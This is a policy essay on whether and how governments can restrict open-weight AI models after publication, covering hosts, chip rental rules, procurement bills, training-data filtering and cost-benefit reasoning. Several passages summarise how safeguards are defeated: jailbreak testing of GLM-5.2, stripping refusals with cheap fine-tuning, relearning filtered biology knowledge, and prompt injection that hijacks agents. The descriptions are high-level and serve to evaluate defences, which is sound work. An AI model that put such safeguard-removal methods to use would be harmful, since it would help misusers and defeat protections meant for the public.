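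None of these restrictions stopped determined, skilled people. Foreign governments wrote their own encryption, hobbyists kept printing guns, and two students rebuilt GPT-2. These cases give little reason to rely on inconvenience to prevent a harm that a handful of such people could cause.

People also tend to keep using whichever version spreads first. US controls on encryption exports applied before most people had a web browser, so weak encryption became the default abroad, and many sites kept it for years after they could have replaced it for free. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the unrestricted model was the default, and people kept using it after its publisher deleted it. Habit therefore helps a restriction imposed before release but undermines one imposed afterwards.

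## What can still be restricted after the weights are public?

Nobody can recall a published model, but most people who use one still rely on a company to supply the file, run the model or rent them chips. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if applied at the right chokepoints, where many users depend on a few suppliers. A government could set rules for download sites, hosts and cloud companies, the businesses and agencies that use the models, the supply of chips, or the next model before its release. Each would stop different people. Most of the measures US politicians have discussed since July 2026 have a different aim, so they would stop hardly any misusers.

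### Download sites

A rule for download sites would need to cover only a few companies, because Hugging Face is the main source of open models. Hugging Face falls under US law, so Congress could require it to remove a model or to check the identity of everyone who downloads one.

An export-style rule would be a poor fit for open models. According to an article in Just Security, developers would have to verify their customers to comply, which would end open access, and export controls do little about domestic misuse. A nationality check would not stop a US citizen from using a model for fraud, for example. Access checks for everyone would close this gap, but they would also put off many honest users.

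Removing a model mainly affects people who won't look far for it, as happened with image models that spread to other sites after earlier removals. Someone who wants Kimi K3 could use ModelScope, a download site run by Alibaba, or a file-sharing link. The file's size is a bigger obstacle for suppliers than for downloaders. A connection of 100 megabits a second can download Kimi K3's 1,400 GB in about 31 hours, but a volunteer sending it to 10,000 people through a cloud company that charges five cents per gigabyte would pay $700,000. File-sharing avoids most of that cost because downloaders pass pieces to each other, but it works well only while enough people keep sharing the model.

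### Hosts and cloud companies

Restricting the companies that host models is more promising, because few people can run the largest models themselves. OpenRouter, for example, sends each request through a company that can refuse it. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

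Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. It also argues that the government should drop export controls that don't achieve their aims, so rules for these firms may appeal even to people who oppose restrictions on weights.

A government could forbid hosts from offering a dangerous model, or allow it on condition that they verify customers, block harmful requests and keep records. These conditions would burden honest customers much less than a ban, and the records could help police trace an attacker. The host's filters would work even on a version of the model that no longer refuses anything.

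Such a rule would mainly affect casual misusers, and criminals who choose open models because they are cheap and convenient. It would bind only hosts that the government can reach. Customers could switch to a host in another country, such as one of the developers' own services in China, or buy access through a reseller who had passed the checks.

Someone who wants to misuse a public model could also rent chips and run it themselves. If an H200 chip costs $3 an hour, the 12 needed to run Kimi K3 cost about $860 a day, which is too much for most teenagers but affordable for a ransomware gang. The company renting out the chips knows who is paying but normally doesn't see what they ask the model. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models, but it never took effect.

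In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing program powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker used the model through a commercial host, the host had a chance to notice and cut them off, but a rule for hosts would have made no difference if they ran it on their own chips.

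### Rules for businesses and agencies

Much of the US debate since July has been about honest users of Chinese models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Between those dates, Axios reported that some officials were again pushing for measures against Chinese models. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes milder options, including limits on government purchases and official security warnings.

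The White House had also considered an executive order on liability, according to a Chinese summary of the Axios story, 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026). The order would have let US companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks. If it had covered hosts, a company serving Kimi K3 to thousands of customers would have taken on a large and unpredictable risk. Many hosts might have dropped Chinese models even though no law banned them. That would have made the models harder for casual misusers to get, but only as a side effect, because hosts would have been liable for leaked data and not for attacks by their customers.

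Another option was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with certain goods and technology without a licence. In late July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the administration seemed certain to add Chinese technology companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had not listed any open-weight developer over alleged distillation. A committee of several departments had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid tension with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

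Adding more developers to the Entity List would probably have done little about models that were already public. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a free model sends the company nothing. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, under its older name Zhipu, and still published GLM-5.3 this September. The House committees note that the US standards agency NIST considers GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Being listed makes it harder for a developer to buy US chips, so any effect on misuse would come through the developer's later models.

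| Measure | Who would have to comply | How far it got | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List for DeepSeek and over 100 others | US suppliers | Committee approval in 2025, no listing by June 2026 | National security |
| Liability order | US companies using Chinese models | Considered, with no order by July | Data security |
| Supply-chain rule | Not reported | Draft in 2025, which officials stopped | Supply-chain security |
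| Public disclosure | US companies using Chinese models | Under discussion in November | Less reliance on China |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced in the House on 1 October | Government security |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Defense Department | Proposed, not law by mid-October | Military security |

The two procurement bills differ in scope. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. An American company could therefore lose government customers because one component of its product is a Chinese model. The Senate's defence bill names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. It also covers "derivative models", which take their weights or training material substantially from a restricted model. Without that clause, a supplier could make small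 changes to Moonshot's Kimi K3, rename it and sell it to the Pentagon.

Derivatives will be hard to identify. A test might reveal that one model's weights are a slightly altered copy of another's, but it would miss a model trained on another model's answers, because the two share no weights. So the Defense Department would often have to rely on what suppliers told it.

The disclosure plan is the mildest of these measures. Companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI, but people who misuse models have no reason to disclose it. Three people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on the technology without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

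### Misuse or dependence on China?

One way to tell a rule's purpose is to check whether it would also cover an equally capable American model. Amazon's Ergo is as easy for a criminal to misuse as a Chinese model with the same capabilities, so a rule against misuse should apply to both. None of the measures in the table would apply to Ergo.

The report that the chairmen of the two House committees published on 20 November is mostly about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models could be even harder to remove, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without saying where it came from. They also warn that developers are changing their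 licence terms. Some now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

These are legitimate concerns, but they are not about misuse. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Making Airbnb switch to another model would not prevent cyberattacks. It also wouldn't cost Alibaba any licence fees, since the committees found that Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer.

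The chairmen also discuss misuse, writing that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars of computing. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and a list of the AI components in each product. These two measures would protect organisations that use the models from hidden flaws. Two others, to evaluate Chinese models systematically and to share information about threats, could help against misuse because defenders would learn earlier what attackers can do.

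Another recommendation is to build an American open-weight alternative. In September Congress was advancing a bill to promote US open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If these efforts succeed, American companies will depend less on China, but people who misuse models will have another capable one to download.

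*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes the same mandatory safety testing for Chinese models as for all others. Tech Policy Press also published an argument for this approach, which describes the threatened curbs as retaliation for alleged distillation from US models. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues against exempting them from duties to reduce risk. A testing requirement would cover Ergo, but the US government could enforce it only against companies with business in the United States. Moonshot could publish a model without testing it, although US hosts could then have to refuse the model.

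### The November rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access, which requires licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad when the chips give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. The United States already restricted shipments of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Customers with US headquarters can qualify for an exclusion.

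The official aim of the remote access rule is to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, as saying the rule would "help protect America’s lead in the AI race". Neither statement mentions people who misuse published models.

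The rule's remote-access provision barely restricts most attackers. It depends on where the customer's company is headquartered, so it does not cover a gang in Europe or a fraudster in the United States. Even for Chinese customers, the threshold of roughly 760 H200 chips is far above what most attackers would need.

The rule matters more for training. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. On 760 chips of similar speed, that would take about five months. A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could therefore train a model like V3, or adapt an existing model, but it would struggle to train one at today's frontier. If the rule delays the next strong open-weight model, it will also delay any misuse of it.

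The rule could also affect hosting. A Chinese developer that serves many customers from rented data centres in South-East Asia may lose some of that capacity, and some customers may then move to hosts that the US government can regulate more easily. The rule has not been in force long enough for anyone to have measured either effect.

### The next model

The only models a government can still keep from the public entirely are those not yet released. Restricting a model before release could affect every type of misuser except those who can build, copy or steal an equivalent. This would work only if the developer complied, and the US government has little direct power over the Chinese developers that publish most of the best open-weight models. China's government does have that power and might be able to use it under its draft export controls. The United States can influence these developers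 mainly by limiting their access to chips and by making US models harder to copy.

Chip controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit how much computing Chinese companies have. But DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models, partly because developers can make progress through more efficient algorithms and designs. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that in July a White House official said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips and by distilling US models, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The controls failed to prevent Kimi K3, whether Moonshot evaded them or managed without banned chips, though the model might have appeared sooner without the controls.

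Developers of closed models can make distillation harder. Zhou summarises several measures that Anthropic described in October. Users can no longer edit the conversation history to draw out the model's reasoning, and a detection system looks for accounts that extract answers in bulk. Suspicious accounts get lower limits, and Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of them. Anthropic reports that these measures cut how much reasoning outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%.

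Anthropic also warned that distillers would move to companies with weaker protection, so it asked other US providers to adopt similar measures. Even if they all did, developers such as Z.AI could still improve their models through their own training. The measures would help most with skills that a developer can learn only from a better model's answers, and nobody has shown how many dangerous skills can be learned only that way.

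The US government has more influence over American releases than over foreign ones. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's new AI framework as a de facto licensing system for models. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. If it applied to open-weight models, officials could delay a release such as Ergo, but not the next model from Moonshot.

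### What a developer can remove before publishing

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data protects every copy of a model, so it does not depend on hosts, download sites or customs officers.

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The published model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. The removal undid about one sixth of the 57.5-point improvement. Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Mythos 5 in the British tests of attacks on company networks.

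That modest result is unsurprising, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The two scores don't show whether further training on the missing material could restore the lost skill.

The evidence for filtering is stronger in biology. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of them, the team first removed documents about topics relevant to biological weapons from the training data. The team flagged documents using a list of terms, then used another AI model to select which of these to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed topics, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

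The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few dozen steps. To undo the filtering, an attacker would therefore need time, computing power and a large collection of relevant text.

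However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A trained biologist who already has the right papers could give them to the model. A novice who doesn't know what to look for would get less help, so filtering probably protects better against novices than against experts.

Filtering may become more effective as models grow. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. Their largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. But these models were much smaller than Kimi K3, and a frontier model might work out some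 of the missing knowledge from the biology left in its training data.

Filtering looks weaker for AI models that work with genetic sequences instead of ordinary language. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. It then became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had not seen, but only slightly better than chance at recognising mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape the immune system. The missing data were public and small enough to collect, so the filter gave much less protection than in the language models.

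OpenAI's own test of gpt-oss-120b is the closest to a realistic attack on a large filtered model. OpenAI trained a copy of the model for biological misuse, and the copy still did worse than o3. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material from the model's original training data, but outsiders cannot tell how much the filtering contributed to this result because OpenAI did not publish an unfiltered version for comparison.

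US law can't require Moonshot or Z.AI to filter their training data. But Congress could bar US hosts from offering the most capable models unless independent tests showed that dangerous biological knowledge was hard to restore to them. Chinese developers that want American customers would then have a commercial reason to filter.

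## Can a restriction increase misuse or cost more than it saves?

A restriction could increase misuse if it drove people to models with weaker safeguards or took useful tools away from defenders. Nobody has measured either effect directly. The drawbacks for research, competition and countries that host their own models are easier to see. Whether a restriction is worth these drawbacks depends largely on how severe a harm it might prevent.

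### When users move to another model

Within days of the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, other developers were advertising replacements. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted one "without the risk of export controls". *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes all three announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than four days to train, so it was coming anyway.

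The order may still have changed which models people chose. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US Commerce Secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". But Chinese models had been gaining users since late 2024, so low prices probably explain more of their growth than the order does.

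Most people who switch models do not intend to misuse them. For example, a company that moves its customer support from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2 does not increase misuse. Switching increases misuse only if misusers also switch and get more help from the new model than from the old one.

Government tests give some idea of how much more help they would get. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks.

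All the US models in the GLM-5.2 comparison were closed, and CAISI tested them with their developers' filters on. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.AI may use in its service. The results therefore don't show whether Chinese developers are more careless than an American company would be when releasing open weights. They also understate what someone determined to misuse GLM-5.2 could get from it, because CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place. The biology test measured how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct.

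Displacement increases misuse when enough attempts move to a substitute with weaker safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safeguards block 80 of every 100 misuse attempts on the restricted model and none on the substitute. Before the restriction, 20 attempts succeed. Afterwards, every attempt that moves to the substitute succeeds, so misuse rises if more than 20 move. If the restricted model is instead open-weight and its removable safeguards block only 10 attempts, 90 succeed before the restriction, and misuse rises only if more than 90 move.

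Displacement is therefore a serious objection to an order like the one in June, which switched off services that Anthropic monitored, but a much weaker objection to withholding the weights of a new model. A fraudster who cannot download that model will use another unmonitored one, give up, or try a closed service whose developer may notice the fraud.

R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. Making the capability harder to use would still deter some casual misusers.

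*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues more broadly that if a restriction leaves people no supervised way to use capable AI, they will turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation, where auditors see less. The evidence is indirect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both examples show people evading rules, but the first involves chips rather than weights, and employees who use forbidden AI tools are rarely trying to harm anyone.

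Gomes would leave weights open and build safeguards into the chips that run them, so that inspectors could check how people use powerful hardware. The safeguards would come mainly with new chips, and older chips would stay in use for years. Gomes also expects less displacement if governments pair a restriction with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. That could keep honest users from moving elsewhere, much as legal streaming attracted some film viewers after the larger piracy blocks, but it would have little effect on misusers. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may cancel some of the gain.

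### Do open models help defenders more than attackers?

The industry letter that Microsoft published, dated 24 July 2026, argues that open weights improve security because they give defenders models as capable as those of attackers and let many teams look for flaws and develop safeguards. It adds that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter cites the history of open-source software, which many people inspect and repair.

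Several signatories, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are cybersecurity companies, so their view deserves some weight. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). On 17 August, after Z.AI launched GLM-5.3, he warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The two statements are compatible, but the second implies that defenders do not automatically gain more than attackers from open-weight models.

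In a reply published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he disputed the claim that broad access would help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

The letter conflates defenders' need for capable models with a need for published weights. Hardly anyone disputes the first, but the second needs separate evidence. The best-documented repairs of 2026, including those in Project Glasswing, came from closed models that defenders used through a service.

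Published weights matter to defenders in narrower cases. A power company may not be allowed to send its network plans to an outside firm. A closed model may refuse to write the exploit a security tester needs to prove that a flaw is real. A closed service can also become unavailable, as Mythos 5 did in June, when even trusted partners lost access for about two weeks.

Researchers could settle the dispute by putting teams of attackers and defenders on the same simulated networks, giving an open model to one side, both or neither, and counting the break-ins. If break-ins fell when both sides had the model, the result would support the letter. The British tests of hacking ability cannot settle the dispute because their simulated networks had no human defenders.

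A second test could use data from real attacks. After a major open-weight release, researchers could measure how quickly attackers exploit newly announced flaws and how quickly organisations install the fixes. They could also ask defenders which parts of their work would stop if they had only closed models. Testing before release, which Amodei wants to use to answer such questions, shows what a model can do but not whether attackers or defenders will make more use of it.

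The evidence so far is slightly against the letter, at least in the short run. Britain's NCSC has linked the rise in attacks since September partly to cheap open models, while the largest published counts of repaired flaws come from closed models. But these counts are biased, because a company that runs an open model privately has little reason to publish what it fixed.

The answer may also differ between hacking and biology. Anyone who runs a server needs to defend it, so a government could not vet all the defenders who might benefit from a hacking model. The people who develop vaccines or screen DNA orders are far fewer and easier to identify. A developer could give them access to a model while withholding its weights from everyone else, so a restriction would hinder biological defence much less.

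### Research that needs the weights

Much safety research can be done through a hosted service, by sending prompts and studying the answers. Other research requires the weights. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a model as it runs to find out how it reaches its answers, and researchers testing whether a safeguard survives tampering have to try altering the weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that auditors with the weights can look for hidden faults, such as a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

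Government testers also benefit from published weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and measured its abilities with nine benchmarks. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before the model's weights did. The testers ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

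A restriction on future models would still let researchers study every model already published. They would lose little at first but more each year, because a safeguard that works on Kimi K3 might fail on a much stronger model. Developers could let outside researchers study the weights on the developers' machines, which would avoid a leak like LLaMA's. But developers would decide who examined their products, unless a law gave independent researchers a right to access the weights.

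### Competition and dependence

Three providers account for about 88% of the AI that US companies use through APIs in their working products, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a company that signed the industry letter. Published weights reduce this concentration because any firm with servers can offer the same model, and competition among hosts lowers the price towards the cost of computing.

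If Chinese companies kept publishing, a US restriction would change who supplied that competition without removing it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and give leadership in open models to other countries. Losing that leadership would hurt the United States, but it should matter little to someone who cares only about misuse.

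Many other countries must choose between running somebody else's model and renting access to one. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. Governments in the remaining countries can still download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local languages, without sending citizens' data abroad.

Sharma accepts that downloading a model gives its owner lasting control over the file, but the chips, cloud services, software tools and trained engineers it depends on may all come from abroad. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 was a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day under US pressure.

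Sharma compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered $1.5 billion in credit to build it, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. Ethiopia later had to split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. With AI, Sharma thinks a country depends on its supplier for the next release, which it needs to keep up. This dependence is still weak, because developers can switch between model families, and South-East Asian projects have deliberately used both American and Chinese ones.

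When a supplier withdraws, customers of a closed service can lose access overnight. A country that hosts its own model from published weights can keep using it, but the model slowly falls behind newer ones.

That possibility became less remote in 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring publication. In October, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that the draft export controls signalled a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights, though it remains uncertain whether that shift will happen.

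China still allowed some open releases that month. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) had predicted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing would let developers publish basic models freely, review frontier models for security, and keep the most sensitive ones at home.

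Under such a system, foreign users might be able to use the strongest Chinese models only as a service. The October draft would exempt access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so it could have the same effect. A ministry that chose open weights to avoid relying on foreign AI services could end up relying on a Chinese one.

Chinese limits would also change the case for American ones. Users would have fewer other capable models to move to, so a US regulator would have less reason to worry about displacement, but an American restriction would do more harm to dependent countries.

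### What opponents of restriction propose instead

The leading US laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes granting this "safe harbor" only to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The safe harbor would not protect them from lawsuits by victims of misuse. Gomes describes a different proposal, by an analyst at R Street, to shield developers of low-risk open models from some liability when other people misuse them.

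Hedlin prefers public funding, in which the US government would promise to pay developers only once they delivered open models that met set standards of performance and safety. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Agencies that need to run their own models would favour secure American open models. Closed laboratories would also sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' outputs.

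AI Frontiers proposes allowing developers to publish weights by default. If necessary, the government could require them to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with government testers and record their reasons for releasing the model. An article in Just Security recommends deciding how to release each model based on its risk, and Özcan and colleagues similarly favour release in tiers.

| Proposal | Likely effect on who uses what | Likely effect on misuse |
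|---|---|---|
| Antitrust safe harbour with scheduled releases | Some honest users move to American models | Small, unless evaluators can block a dangerous release |
| Public payment for safer open models | The same, and more American models | Small, unless other developers copy the safeguards |
| Sale of distillation rights | American open models improve faster | Could rise, because the lag would shrink |
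| Outside evaluation, with the developer deciding | Little change | Some reduction if developers act on bad results |

These are predictions, since nobody has tried any of the four at the proposed scale. The first two would mostly change which models honest people use. A criminal who can already download GLM-5.3 has no reason to choose a safer American model.

Safer open models could still reduce harm by protecting the people who use them. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it works for them. CAISI found that no publicly available attack of this kind hijacked GLM-5.2, but that it was hijacked sooner than closed US models when an automated system kept devising new attacks. A company that switched to a more resistant model would be harder to attack this way.

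Hedlin also hopes American methods would spread through new releases, and compares this to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Spreading these methods is the most promising way for public spending to reduce misuse. Moonshot has already removed hacking material from one model's training data, so at least one Chinese developer is willing to give up some ability for safety. Cheap methods that barely affect ordinary performance would have the best chance of spreading.

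If the safe harbour lets evaluators refuse a model, it still restricts publication, and the government must still decide how dangerous a model must be to justify refusal. If evaluators cannot refuse, the safe harbour could force a laboratory to publish a model it would rather withhold. A scheduled release adds little risk if the model is weaker than those already public, but a weaker model also gives users less reason to switch from Chinese models.

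Faster government testing would help under any of these plans. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months. The Kimi K3 assessment took days. Publishing results that quickly gives defenders some warning, even when nobody can stop the release.

### Weighing the cost against the severity of the harm

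A restriction is worth its cost if

p × L > C

where p is the reduction in the chance of a harm, L is the loss if that harm happens, and C is everything the restriction costs in research, competition and defence. For a harm that happens all the time, such as fraud, p × L is simply the losses prevented.

Suppose a restriction costs $2 billion a year (all the figures here are invented). If criminals use the restricted models for fraud worth $10 billion a year, the restriction must prevent a fifth of that fraud to break even, which would be hard with so many substitutes available. Now suppose that misuse of such models has a 1% chance each year of causing a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The restriction breaks even if it lowers the chance from 1% to 0.98%.

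When the possible loss is larger, a smaller reduction in its probability can justify a restriction with the same drawbacks. So someone can sensibly oppose restrictions meant to prevent fraud but support them for a model that could help create a pandemic virus.

This reasoning is risky because nobody can measure a fall from 1% to 0.98%. If a tiny, speculative probability is enough, a government could justify restricting almost anything. AI Frontiers argues that regulators should also consider how confident they are in an estimate, and should restrict open models only when the evidence meets a minimum standard. It wrote in August 2025 that the best models gave malicious users negligible advantages. That is no longer true of hacking, but the argument about confidence still holds.

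A restriction can also add a small chance of catastrophe. If it slowed vaccine research enough to raise the yearly chance of a disastrous pandemic by 0.02 percentage points, the whole benefit in the example would vanish. A regulator who counts the small chance that a restriction prevents a disaster must also count the small chance that it causes one. The argument for restriction is more convincing when it rests on a testable claim, such as that a model helps novices in a laboratory much more than any published model does.

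Waiting for strong evidence is risky because published weights cannot be recalled. A regulator can reduce this problem by choosing a less harmful restriction, which lowers C. A three-month hold on one model, with access for vaccine developers and independent researchers, does far less harm than a permanent ban on all models above a certain size, so weaker evidence can justify the hold.

But even an enormous L does not justify a restriction that changes nothing. If a would-be attacker is able and willing to download an equally capable model from another country, p is close to zero, no matter how terrible the attack would be.
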